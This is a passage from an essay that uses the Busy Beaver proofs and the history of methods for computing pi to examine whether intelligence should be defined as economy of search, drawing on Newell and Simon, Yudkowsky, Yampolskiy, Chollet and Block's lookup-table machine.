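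A computer could go through the whole list of machines, but running them all would not be enough, because some never stop. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that a large online collaboration completed in 2024. The proof begins with an empty table of instructions and fills in an entry only when the running machine reaches it. If the first instruction is to write a 0, move right and stay in the same state, the machine will move right forever and never use the other nine entries, so this one observation settles about 794 billion machines. Many of the rest are copies with the states renamed, or mirror images that swap left and right. Removing these leaves one machine for every 92,000 on the original list.

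A program that looks for repeated behaviour settled almost 97% of the remaining machines. For most of the others, the proof uses a set of situations that includes the starting one. No instruction leads out of the set, and the machine never halts within it, so we know, without simulating every step, that it runs forever. No general method worked on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps.

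The final check takes 45 minutes, not counting two years of work by the people who designed the tests. They spent most of their effort finding regularities, which the computer then applied.

There are about 6 × 10^16 six-state machines. The same reductions leave about 33 billion, and by 2025 the collaboration had settled all but about 1,214 of them. Whether one of the remaining machines, Antihydra, halts depends on a simple sequence. Start with 8, and replace each even number x with 3x/2 and each odd one with (3x − 1)/2. The machine halts only if the sequence at some point contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The estimated chance of this is less than one in 10^224,000,000, but that doesn't prove the machine never halts, and a faster computer would show only that it hasn't halted yet.

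Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the sixth value. They admit that such forecasts have a poor record, quoting a 1990 prediction that nobody would ever prove the fifth. There are far fewer six-state machines than the 2^7825 ways of splitting the first 7,825 numbers, yet researchers have finished only the larger search. A capable searcher can cover some spaces that are far too large to check case by case, but only if they have enough structure to rule out cases in bulk.

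## Computing digits of pi by patience and by better methods

Pi is a good test of patience against intelligence because people have spent more than 2,000 years finding better ways to calculate it. The commenter under *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* estimated that an intelligent calculator would need about a minute on a desktop computer to reach the ten-billionth digit. We can check that estimate and work out how far someone could get with patience alone.

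### How far patience gets

In 1674 Gottfried Leibniz found one of the simplest formulas for pi:

π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …

After N terms, the Leibniz series gives pi with an error of about 1/N. Ten terms give 3.04, and a thousand give 3.1406. Each extra digit takes ten times as many terms, so d digits take about 10^d. For ten billion digits, the number of terms is a one followed by ten billion zeros. Under Lloyd's limit, the observable universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. If all of them had gone into this series, at one operation per term, they would have produced about 120 digits.

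William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, got much further by hand. *The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora, 2026) recounts that in 1853 he published pi to 607 decimal places, more than anyone before. A mistake made the later places wrong, but the correct part was still several times longer than the universe's 120 digits. He was very patient, but he also had a better formula.

That formula came from John Machin in 1706. It uses the arctangent, the angle that has a given tangent, which James Gregory had already written as a series:

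arctan x = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − x⁷/7 + …

Leibniz's formula is this series with x = 1, and it converges slowly because the powers of 1 never shrink. With x = 1/5, each power is 25 times smaller than the one before, so each term adds about 1.4 digits. Machin proved that π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239) and used it to calculate 100 digits of π (Guillera Goyanes, 2008, *History of the formulas and algorithms for π*). With these smaller values of x, the number of terms needed no longer grows exponentially with the number of digits. Ten billion digits would take about seven billion terms of the first series and two billion of the second.

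In the 1980s the brothers David and Gregory Chudnovsky found a much faster series, building on work that Srinivasa Ramanujan published in 1914:

1/π = 12 × Σ (−1)^n (6n)! (545140134n + 13591409) / ((3n)! (n!)³ 640320^(3n + 3/2))

The sum runs over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each term is roughly 150 trillion times smaller than the one before, so each adds about 14 digits. The n = 0 term alone gives 3.1415926535897, and Leibniz's series would need about 17 trillion terms to get that close. The Chudnovskys also proved that no series of Ramanujan's type converges faster if the number raised to the power n is rational.

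| Method | Digits gained | Needed for ten billion digits |
|---|---|---|
| Leibniz's series (1674) | One for every tenfold increase in terms | 10^10,000,000,000 terms |
| Archimedes' polygons (about 250 BC) | 0.6 per doubling of the sides | 17 billion doublings |
| Machin's formula (1706) | 1.4 per term of the slower series | 7 billion terms, plus 2 billion of the other |
| Ramanujan's fastest series (1914) | 8 per term | 1.25 billion terms |
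| Chudnovsky series (1980s) | 14 per term | 700 million terms |
| Gauss's averaging method (1800) | Doubles at each step | About 33 steps |

### What each term costs

The last row of the table shows Carl Friedrich Gauss's method, which starts with the numbers 1 and 1/√2 and repeatedly replaces them with their average and the square root of their product. The two numbers quickly converge, and a formula turns the result into pi. The method takes only 33 steps, but each one involves multiplications and a square root on numbers ten billion digits long. Guillera Goyanes adds that methods of this kind need full accuracy throughout and don't correct their own errors, so record computations have often used series instead.

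Counting terms is also misleading for Machin's formula. A computer that adds the terms one at a time has to do long division on a number of up to ten billion digits for each one. All nine billion terms would take about 10^20 single-digit steps, or 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. The Chudnovsky series needs 13 times fewer terms, but adding them this way would still take centuries.

Programs therefore combine neighbouring terms into one exact fraction, then combine neighbouring fractions, and so on. The numbers become huge only near the end, when few multiplications remain. The programs also need a faster way to multiply, because the method taught in school takes 10^20 single-digit multiplications for two ten-billion-digit numbers, which would cancel out the time saved.

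For example, 23 × 14 normally takes four single-digit multiplications, but this method takes three. If we write the numbers as 2x + 3 and x + 4, where x is 10, their product has the form ax² + bx + c, and its values at three points are enough to find a, b and c. At x = 0 the product is 3 × 4 = 12, at x = 1 it is 5 × 5 = 25, and at x = −1 it is 1 × 3 = 3. So a is 2, b is 11 and c is 12, and setting x back to 10 gives 200 + 110 + 12 = 322.

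The saving grows as the numbers get longer. The fast Fourier transform calculates the values at many well-chosen points together, reusing intermediate results. This cuts the work of multiplying two n-digit numbers from about n² steps to little more than n log n. With fast multiplication, the time for the whole Chudnovsky calculation grows as n(log n)³, according to the mathematics site The Aperiodical. For ten billion digits that is about 4 × 10^14 (using logarithms to base 2), around 270,000 times less than 10^20. The comparison is rough because it ignores constant factors, but the gain is clearly very large.

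### A digit without the ones before it

All these methods calculate the earlier digits on the way to the one we want. In 1989 Peter Borwein and his brother Jonathan claimed that finding a single binary digit of pi could not be easier than finding all the previous ones. A few years later Peter Borwein helped to discover a way to skip them. Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe (1996), in *On the Rapid Computation of Various Polylogarithmic Constants*, which appeared in a journal in 1997, gave this formula:

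π = Σ (1/16^k) × (4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6))

The sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The formula gives digits in hexadecimal, or base 16, which uses 0 to 9 and then A to F. In this base, pi begins 3.243F6A88.

*Computing the nth digit of π directly* (2025) introduces the idea with ordinary decimals. To isolate the fourth decimal of pi, we multiply pi by 1,000 to get 3141.592…, discard the whole number, and multiply what remains by 10. The result is 5.92…, so the digit is 5. To find the hexadecimal digit in position d + 1, we start by multiplying pi by 16^d.

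Discarding the whole-number parts saves nearly all the work. After the multiplication, the formula contains fractions such as 16^(d−k)/(8k+5). We need only the fractional part of each, which depends only on the remainder when we divide the top by the bottom. For example, 17/5 is 3.4 and 2/5 is 0.4, so we can replace 17 with its remainder, 2.

To get the second hexadecimal digit, we set d = 1 and add up the terms:

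- For k = 0, the top of each fraction contains 16. Dividing it by 1, 4, 5 and 6 leaves remainders of 0, 0, 1 and 4, so the term is 0 − 0 − 1/5 − 4/6 = −0.86667.
- For k = 1, the term is 4/9 − 2/12 − 1/13 − 1/14 = 0.12943.
- For k = 2, it is (4/17 − 2/20 − 1/21 − 1/22)/16 = 0.00264.
- For k = 3, it is 0.00008, and later terms are too small to matter.

The total is −0.73452. Whole numbers make no difference here, so we can add 1 to get 0.26548. Multiplying by 16 gives 4.25, so the second digit is 4.

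For the ten-billionth digit, the early terms contain powers of 16 with about 12 billion decimal digits. The computer never has to write these out, because it can find the remainder by repeated squaring. Suppose we want the remainder when 16⁸ is divided by 13. Dividing 16 by 13 leaves 3. Squaring that gives 9, the remainder for 16². Squaring again gives 81, which leaves 3 when divided by 13, so 3 is the remainder for 16⁴. One more squaring gives 9, the remainder for 16⁸, and we never had to calculate 16⁸ itself, which is 4,294,967,296. Even when the power is ten billion, the method takes fewer than 70 multiplications of fairly small numbers.

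Bailey and colleagues found that the ten-billionth hexadecimal digit of pi is 9 and the billionth is 8. In *Distant decimals of π*, Bertot, Rideau and Théry (2017) confirmed the billionth digit with an algorithm they had proved correct in Coq, a program for checking proofs. The computation took 19 hours inside Coq.

The formula saves memory more than time. Finding the nth digit still takes about n terms, and Bailey and colleagues calculated that for large enough n their method is very slightly slower than the fastest known way of computing all n digits. They called that comparison misleading because their method needs only a modest computer and no arithmetic on huge numbers.

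### Decimal digits are harder

The commenter presumably meant a decimal digit, and the formula doesn't give those. Converting from hexadecimal doesn't help, because a distant decimal digit depends on all the hexadecimal digits before it.

Plouffe's *On the computation of the n'th decimal digit of various transcendental numbers* (1996) gave a method that finds a single decimal digit with very little memory. Its running time grows as n³(log n)³, and Plouffe called it more theoretical than practical. Bellard's *Computation of the n'th digit of pi in any base in O(n^2)* (1997) cut this to n², which made the millionth digit practical. But for the ten-billionth digit, n² is 10^20 steps, as many as adding up Machin's series term by term.

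*A formula for the n'th digit of π and π^n* (Plouffe, 2022) gives another method, which uses a sequence of fractions called the Bernoulli numbers. Large Bernoulli numbers are very close to an expression that contains a power of pi, so the nth digit of pi can be calculated from the nth Bernoulli number. Plouffe gives the record for computing Bernoulli numbers as the 100-millionth, so the method would reach only that digit of pi. The practical way to find the ten-billionth decimal digit is still to compute all ten billion.

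### Checking the one-minute claim

*y-cruncher* lists timings for Yee's program of the same name, which has set most of the recent records for pi. The fastest mainstream desktops listed take between 190 and 200 seconds to compute ten billion digits. A workstation with 36 processor cores takes 79 seconds, and a rented server with 192 cores takes 44. So "about a minute" is roughly a third of the time a good desktop needs today, but close to the time an expensive workstation needs.

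In 2011, when the commenter wrote, it was much further off. A four-core desktop processor from 2008 takes nearly nine minutes to compute one billion digits, even with recent software. Ten billion would take roughly two hours, if the computer had enough memory.

The claim would have been closer to the truth for hexadecimal digits. In *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi*, Yee and Kondo describe a 2013 record that took 94 days with the Chudnovsky series. They checked the result in 46 hours with a formula by Bellard that gives isolated hexadecimal digits. Those digits were about a thousand times further out than the ten-billionth, so computing the ten-billionth on the same computer would have taken less than three minutes.

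In these timings, faster hardware helped far less than better mathematics. A top desktop processor from 2024 computes a billion digits in 15 seconds, 36 times faster than the one from 2008, while better mathematics gave a speedup of roughly 270,000 times.

As of late 2026, the record for computing pi is 314 trillion decimal digits. The technology publication StorageReview finished the computation in November 2025, after 110 days on a single server with 384 cores. ScienceAlert's *Pi Day* describes brute force, meaning more processors and storage, as often the simplest way to extend the record. Computational patience combined with a very good method is a better description, because nobody is testing candidates one by one.

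### The patient calculator already has a good method

With Leibniz's series, no physical calculator could reach the ten-billionth digit, however long it ran. With Machin's formula and term-by-term arithmetic, a single computer could finish in 3,000 years, but only because Gregory and Machin had already worked out the mathematics. The intelligent calculator still has to work through 700 million terms, so the comparison is between a good method and a better one, both of which need a lot of computing.

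The phrase "figure out how to do it" also leaves out a lot of work. Mathematicians took about 300 years to get from Leibniz's series to the Chudnovskys', and they didn't always understand the methods they were using. In 1985 Bill Gosper computed 17 million digits with a series of Ramanujan's that nobody had yet proved correct. A sufficiently intelligent machine might discover all of this much faster, but we can't infer how much faster from this example.

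A more serious problem is that computing pi is a calculation with a guaranteed answer. Before starting, we know that the ten-billionth digit exists and that several procedures will find it. It is a very odd search problem, since there are only ten candidates and all the difficulty is in testing them. A guess has a one in ten chance of being right.

A better method for computing pi shortens one long calculation. Design problems often have far too many candidates, each of which takes comparatively little work to test, so a shortcut has to rule out designs that nobody has examined. The definition of pi also gives mathematicians a great deal of structure to use. An engineer looking for a battery that charges in ten seconds may have no such structure, and the battery may not be possible. The success of the Chudnovsky series is therefore very weak evidence that open-ended design problems have shortcuts.

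### Searching for a formula

Finding the 1997 formula was much more like a design problem. Its discoverers didn't know whether a suitable formula existed, there were a great many candidates, and they could test each one by computing its value and comparing it with pi.

According to Guillera Goyanes, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe noticed in 1995 that a well-known series for the natural logarithm of 2 gives isolated binary digits, because its terms contain powers of 2. They wanted a similar series for pi, so with David Bailey they looked for one with a computer program called PSLQ. Bailey and Borwein (2020), in *PSLQ*, explain that such programs look for integer relations. An integer relation for a list of numbers is a set of whole numbers, not all zero, one for each number in the list. When we multiply each number by its whole number, the results add up to zero. For log 2, log 3 and log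 12, the whole numbers 2, 1 and −1 work, because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

The team gave PSLQ pi and seven infinite sums. Each sum adds up 1/((8k+j) × 16^k) over all k, with j running from 1 to 7. The program returned the coefficients −1, 4, 0, 0, −2, −1, −1 and 0, which give the formula. The proof is a short exercise in calculus, and Bailey and colleagues remark that it "entirely conceals the route to discovery", which they describe as a mixture of "inspired guessing and extensive searching".

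The guessing probably mattered more than the searching in this case. If each of the eight whole numbers lies between −4 and 4, there are only 43 million combinations, and a modern computer could easily test them all by brute force. But somebody first had to think of those seven sums, and so choose a space that contained the answer and was small enough to search.

People have also discovered many formulas for pi more than once. In *From Euler to AI*, Raz, Shalyt and colleagues (2025) used language models to pick out formulas for pi from 455,050 scientific papers and a program to check each one numerically. They found 385 distinct formulas. When they rewrote each as the simplest rule that produces its successive approximations from earlier ones, 153 different rules remained. One continued fraction published in 1999 had already appeared in 1656.

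Another program looked for pairs of formulas that converge in similar ways and tried to prove that one could be turned into the other. The researchers proved relations between 360 of the 385 formulas, or 94%, and linked a series that Ramanujan published in 1914 to one from a 2020 paper. They also derived 166 of the formulas, or 43%, from a single conservative matrix field, a three-dimensional grid in which each step has a matrix, or small table of numbers, attached. Multiplying the matrices along any route between two points gives the same result. Walking in different directions produces different formulas, including ones by Euler and Gauss.

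The grid's structure makes searching easier, since anyone who has it can choose a direction and read off a formula. The researchers generated 1,693 formulas this way. By a measure that adjusts for the length of each step on the grid, the best converge twice as fast as any older formula they had placed there. But the one they print as an example gains only about 1.5 digits per term, close to Machin's formula and far fewer than the Chudnovskys'. The grid itself came out of an earlier large-scale computer search for formulas.

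No one has had comparable success with decimal digits. Bailey and colleagues used PSLQ to look for formulas like theirs in every base from 2 to 128, with as many as 32 fractions in each term and whole numbers of up to about 12 digits. The largest cases have around 10^400 combinations, far too many to test one by one, but PSLQ can rule out whole ranges without testing each combination. Apart from base 16, they found no such formulas. They also report a proof by J. P. Buhler that formulas of this form can exist only when the base is a power of 2 or of its square root, which excludes base 10. Neither the search nor the proof rules out a more complicated formula that would give distant decimal digits with little computation.

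## Defining intelligence as economy of search

The commenter who contrasted the two pi calculators assumed that intelligence shows in how little work a result takes. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had argued for a similar view decades earlier in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. They held that people and computers both solve problems by searching, and that intelligence lies in searching well.

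According to Newell and Simon, stating a problem requires a test for solutions and a generator, which is a procedure for producing candidates. Their example is an equation, such as 7X + 3 = 4X + 3,000,018. A crude generator produces 0, 1, 2 and so on, and reaches the answer, 1,000,005, after more than a million tries. A better generator uses the rule that doing the same thing to both sides leaves the solution unchanged. It compares the equation with the target form, "X = a number", and removes the differences. Subtracting 4X gives 3X + 3 = 3,000,018, subtracting 3 gives 3X = 3,000,015, and dividing by 3 gives the answer without producing any wrong candidates.

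This works only because equations have structure. Newell and Simon say that intelligence can appear only if the solutions follow some pattern, the searcher can detect it, and the generator can act on it. If the solutions are scattered at random, no searcher can be more intelligent than another, though one may be luckier. The guesser who hears only "no" is in this position. When there is a pattern, intelligence "consists in making wise choices of what to do next".

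Newell and Simon found their best evidence in chess. The programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches before a move, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred. Newell and Simon attributed much of the difference to memory, estimating that a master recognises about 50,000 patterns and knows what each one suggests. They also wrongly thought that brute force was an unpromising route to good chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining about 200 million positions a second. That doesn't refute their view of intelligence, but anyone who holds it has to accept that Kasparov may have shown more intelligence than Deep Blue even though he lost.

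Newell and Simon also discuss the problem of covering a chessboard with dominoes when two corners are missing. They say that trying every arrangement would take "heavenly patience", and they would give high marks to a system that thought of counting colours instead. But they suggest that such a system may not have escaped search, only moved it from the possible coverings to the possible ways of describing the problem. Anyone who wants to measure economy has to decide whether the search for a good description counts.

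### Scoring a result in bits

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that starts with the result alone. *Measuring Optimization Power* explains how to calculate it. We rank all the possible outcomes by how much the searcher wants them, count those at least as good as the one achieved, and compare that number with the total:

optimisation power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

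Optimisation power is measured in bits. Suppose an engineer chooses from a million bridge designs and picks the best. Only one design in the million is at least that good, so the engineer's optimisation power is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Somebody choosing at random would do as well about as often as a tossed coin lands heads 20 times in a row. If the engineer picks the eighth best design, eight designs in a million are at least that good, or one in 125,000, and the score falls to about 17 bits. Each extra bit means that half as many designs are at least as good as the one chosen.

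Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* is a Toyota Corolla. Almost no other arrangement of its atoms would be a car, so its designers hit a tiny target, even though the same atoms could make a better car.

The score depends on rank and ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong post from 2012, objects that an AI might find a solution ten thousand bits harder to reach than the human one but only slightly better, which would be nothing to fear. A commenter replied that the small gain is due to the problem itself. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The reply seems right, but it means that nobody can tell how much a discovery matters from the number of bits alone.

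A more serious objection is that the score doesn't account for the time or number of tests needed to get the result. In the guessing game both players name the right number, so both get 20 bits. A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that, if we leave out time and tests, the best method is usually exhaustive search, because it never misses the best candidate and so nothing can outscore it. A commenter under the 2012 post made the same complaint, saying that a "brain-dead algorithm" got full marks under the measure.

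A defender answered that the outcome already reflects any limit on resources. If someone will destroy an AI in a year and it is still working through its list by then, it has achieved nothing and scores zero. The critic replied that the limit still has to be specified, because the same search scores differently after ten minutes than after ten years.

After N random tests, a brute-force searcher can expect to have found a candidate in roughly the best 1/N of the space, which is a score of log₂ N bits. At a billion tests a second, that comes to about 39 bits after ten minutes and 58 after ten years. The measure's defender accepted that the score belongs to a particular system, including its hardware and power supply, and that it fails as a measure of an algorithm in the abstract. On those terms it works as a measure of power, but it can't separate intelligence from speed or longer searching,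 since a faster computer or more time raises the score without any change in method.

### What to divide by

Yudkowsky distinguishes intelligence from optimisation power. *Optimization* suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and defines intelligence as efficient optimisation. Evolution makes butterflies, which engineers can't, but it is stupid by this standard because it uses vastly more time and material than an engineer would. In the guessing game, the halving player gets about one bit per guess, while the brute-force player gets 0.00004 bits.

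Dividing works well there because both players reach the same result, but it works badly when the results differ. In a reply to critics, Yudkowsky compared a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed.

If each operation could test one candidate, a trillion random tests would be expected to reach about 40 bits, so the first mind might be using brute force. Matching the second mind's result by brute force would take about 10^24 tests, a trillion times as many.

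| Searcher | Bits achieved | Tests | Bits per test | Bits expected from brute force with as many tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving player | 20 | 19 | About 1 | 4 |
| Brute-force player | 20 | 500,000 | 0.00004 | 19 |
| Mind with a trillion operations | 40 | 10^12 | 4 × 10^-11 | 40 |
| Mind with two trillion operations | 80 | 2 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^-11 | 41 |

Comparing the second column with the last is more informative than dividing. Brute-force search needs twice as many tests for each additional bit, so a ratio penalises anyone who attempts a hard problem. Yudkowsky conceded that dividing was naive and called it little more than a reminder to consider resources.

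The economist Robin Hanson wanted to replace the ratio with a production function, which describes how a factory's output depends on its labour, machines and materials. For a mind, the inputs might be time, memory, energy and data, and we would ask how much the output improves with a little more of each. Unlike a ratio, a production function can account for diminishing returns. If a chess player finds the best move in one minute and spends nine more checking it, the ratio gives them a tenth of the score for the same move, though they are no less intelligent. Hanson admitted that it would be hard to say which of the inputs and features make up the system's intelligence.

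Yudkowsky replied that economists can add up different inputs because markets give those inputs prices, and that someone still has to value them. The memories that go into an essay have no market price. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind outranks another if it gets better results from the same resources, and many pairs would be left unranked. The halving player beats the brute-force player without using more of anything that matters, so that comparison needs no prices. Kasparov examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue, but he had also spent most of his life learning chess, and there is no obvious way to convert years of practice into a number of positions.

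Any version of the measure has trouble accounting for past effort. *Measuring Optimization Power* says that Deep Blue was a one-time effort for its programmers, although the program has to search afresh in every game. Counting only the search during the game leaves out the programmers' work, but if we include it, we should presumably also include the work of Kasparov's teachers, and perhaps the evolution of his brain. A commenter on *Optimization* noted that the same person would build a far better car today than in the early 1900s, and on a desert island might manage a litter or a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason to speak of optimisation processes instead of individual optimisers, since building a nuclear power plant takes a whole economy and a history of science.

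The same problem affects the pi example. Anybody can download Yee's program and have ten billion digits a few minutes later without knowing what an infinite series is. The computation is very economical, but Ramanujan, the Chudnovskys and Yee made it so, not the person running the program.

Some problems are also just easy. A commenter on the 2012 post compared two tasks. In the first, the searcher knows x and z and has to find a y for which x + y = z. In the second, the searcher has to find true-or-false values that give a logical formula a chosen result. If a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either task, they are worth the same number of bits. But the first is subtraction, and nobody knows a fast method that always works for the second. Dividing by resources makes this worse, because a pocket calculator subtracts in so few steps that its ratio would be very high. A score for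 economy therefore means little unless the searchers face the same problem, or the same wide range of problems.

### Saving steps and saving practice

In *Efficiency Theory*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2011) defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms that are more efficient than brute force, and general intelligence as the same ability across many kinds of problem. Brute force is a suitable baseline because it takes almost no intelligence to invent or understand, yet gives exact answers to very hard problems given enough time.

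On this definition, intelligence lies mainly in designing a method and much less in running it, which helps account for past effort. The credit for the Chudnovskys' series goes to them, not to someone who downloads the program. Yampolskiy also proposes ranking algorithms by the least intelligence needed to devise or understand them. He admits that nobody can compute this at present, and suggests counting the papers published on a problem as a rough substitute. This count would be a very rough measure, because researchers also write many papers about problems that are merely fashionable.

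Yampolskiy treats knowledge in the same way. Suppose you want to send somebody two prime numbers of 87 digits each. You could write them out, or you could send their 174-digit product and ask the recipient to factor it. Both messages identify the same two numbers, but the second requires a huge computation to recover them. Yampolskiy holds that only the first message conveys knowledge, because the recipient can use it immediately.

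In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A system scores higher the more its new tasks differ from what it has practised, and lower the more practice and built-in knowledge it needed. Chollet does not measure skill directly because a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or hand-written rules.

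These definitions can rate the same program very differently. A program might see three examples of a new puzzle and then test billions of possible rules until one fits. It needed very little practice, so it could do well by Chollet's definition, which doesn't count the computing used. It does badly by Yampolskiy's definition because it uses brute force. Another program might study a hundred million chess games and then pick good moves with hardly any search. It saves many steps but needed far more practice than any person could get in a lifetime. Chollet's definition also barely applies to the two pi calculators, since neither of them is learning a skill.

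### A machine that looks up every reply

If intelligence depends on economy, two systems could behave identically and still differ in intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block devised the best-known example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view that a system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it can respond sensibly to whatever anybody says to it. This view was inspired by Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

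Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always responds sensibly. To keep the responses consistent, the programmers might choose those Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on for an hour.

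The machine gives a sensible reply to everything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good joke, one of the programmers thought of that joke beforehand. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

Block's machine is also awkward for the definition of intelligence as economy of search, though at first it seems to support it. Block describes a version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, so the machine only has to follow one branch for each remark and hardly searches at all. If we count only the steps it takes during the conversation, it is probably more economical than Aunt Bertha. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) explains that, with enough memory, a lookup table can cut computing to a minimum. The definition gives Block's verdict only if we also count the memory or the programmers'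 work.

Both are enormous. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which allows 10^1500 possible conversations. The tree needs only one reply to each of the judge's remarks, so only the judge's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, but that still leaves 10^750 branches.

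Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He also suggests that a smaller machine might be enough. It could use Basic English, which has 850 words, and would only have to match ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and complain about the test.

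In the essay "Fast Thinking" (1987), Daniel Dennett gave a reason to take the practical limits more seriously. He argued that speed matters to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is relevant in time to act on it isn't intelligent in any useful sense. He was answering Searle's Chinese Room, but the point applies equally to Block's table. No signal travels faster than light, so if the table filled the observable universe, the machine might need billions of years to fetch a reply.

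The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated the longest Turing test such a machine could pass. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he tried to reconcile the usual view among philosophers, that passing the test doesn't guarantee intelligence, with the strong sense that a machine that passed would be intelligent. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) adds the time needed to send information from one part of the machine to another, which shortens the longest test it could pass. Shieber's summary, *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015), puts the limit at a few seconds at most, assuming only the laws of physics.

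A cruder calculation with Block's own numbers also gives a short test. Cosmologists' estimates suggest that no observable process can involve more than about 10^122 bits. If there are 10^15 possible remarks at each turn, that is enough to store replies to about eight successive remarks.

Shieber and Block can both be right, because Shieber's claim is about evidence and Block's is about definition. A machine that talks sensibly for an hour can't be working from a complete table, so its conversation is good evidence that it uses a more economical method. But that doesn't make sensible conversation the definition of intelligence.

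The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the table differently in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Suppose two people never exchange more than 10^20 bits, a very generous limit, before one decides that the other is conscious. A table of every possible exchange would then be finite, so a computer using it could in principle pass the test. Anyone who thinks that computers can never pass must therefore argue that passing would take too many resources. The table does, because it grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. But a sceptic would also have to show that no program can do much better, and Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for that.

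There is now strong evidence against it. Some language models that can talk sensibly for hours fit on an ordinary hard drive.

Aaronson also discusses a common reply to Searle, which applies to Block's table as well. According to this reply, a giant table would understand nothing, but a compact program that gave the same answers would be different, because to explain how it managed with so little memory, we would have to suppose that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this very interesting because it would mean that whether a system has a mind depends on the difference between exponential growth and something slower. He declines to take a position on whether that is true.

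Block had anticipated this kind of definition. Newell and Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, so their supporters might define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without one. Block says this concedes his main point, since it puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also thinks it unclear whether "averting" an explosion means avoiding it altogether or postponing it for long enough. If postponing is enough, a lookup machine might count as intelligent in a short test. But people may not count as intelligent if they have to avoid the explosion altogether, because our brains may only postpone it too.

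Block's other counterexample is a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. This method avoids a combinatorial explosion, because two hours of conversation take only twice as much work as one. Block still thinks the computer wouldn't be intelligent, since it would be calculating trajectories rather than thinking about the conversation.

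These objections are strong against a definition that draws a sharp line between explosive and non-explosive methods, but much weaker if economy is a matter of degree. People put off the explosion for a lifetime and the table for only a few seconds, which is a large enough difference for most purposes. The particle calculator isn't economical either, because it would have to follow something like 10^28 atoms to produce what a brain produces on about 20 watts. It is also less clear that the calculator lacks intelligence, since somebody could reasonably say that the simulated person is doing the thinking.

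### Whether only the results matter

The opposing view is that a system's intelligence depends on what it can achieve, however it does so. Newell and Simon come close to this view earlier in the same lecture, when they say that we measure a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends despite the variations, difficulties and complexities of its task. They don't mention there how much search the system needs.

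Their two statements are more compatible than they seem. Any real system has limited time and memory, so it can't use brute force on every task if it has to handle many different ones. Someone who judges systems by their results across a wide enough range of tasks will therefore usually favour economical ones too. The two standards lead to different judgments mainly when the task is narrow and the computer is large, as with Deep Blue.

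Results are also what matter most to anyone affected by them. *Optimization* argues that an AI able to wipe out humanity would be just as deadly if somebody called it mechanical and "not really intelligent". Similarly, a cure for malaria would be just as welcome from a brute-force searcher as from a brilliant one. Yudkowsky thinks optimisation power is the idea we need for questions about danger or benefit.

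Another way to defend judging by behaviour is to deny that Block's machine behaves intelligently. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that a judge could detect the machine's lack of intelligence from its use of language, without examining its inner workings, for instance by asking about this morning's news. Block had already considered that question and answered that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe, who has heard no news for 25 years. But a castaway can learn the news from the judge and discuss it, while the machine can do this only if its programmers foresaw what the judge would report.

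Block denies that he is giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He gives the example of a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones waits for one grandmaster's move, plays it against the other, and carries the reply back to the first board. The grandmasters are effectively playing each other, so Jones is certain to draw both games or win one and lose one. Anyone who saw only the games would think him brilliant, but would change their mind on learning how he did it. Block concludes that our ordinary idea of intelligence already allows for performances that look intelligent but aren't.

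This is convincing about how people use the word, but it doesn't show that they are right to use it that way. We can test whether the two sides disagree about anything else by dropping the word. They would then agree about which moves Jones made and how he chose them. They would also agree about what would happen if conditions changed, which is more useful to know. If one grandmaster goes home, Jones can't keep playing well. If the number in the guessing game gets much longer, only the halving player can still find it. If the conversation runs past an hour, Block's machine has no stored replies left.

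A system's method matters even to people who care only about results, because it determines which results the system could get on larger or unfamiliar problems. Block goes further and holds that two systems could respond alike in every possible circumstance and still differ in intelligence. Even if he is right, the two systems would make the same discoveries.

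## When a search has a shortcut and when it has none

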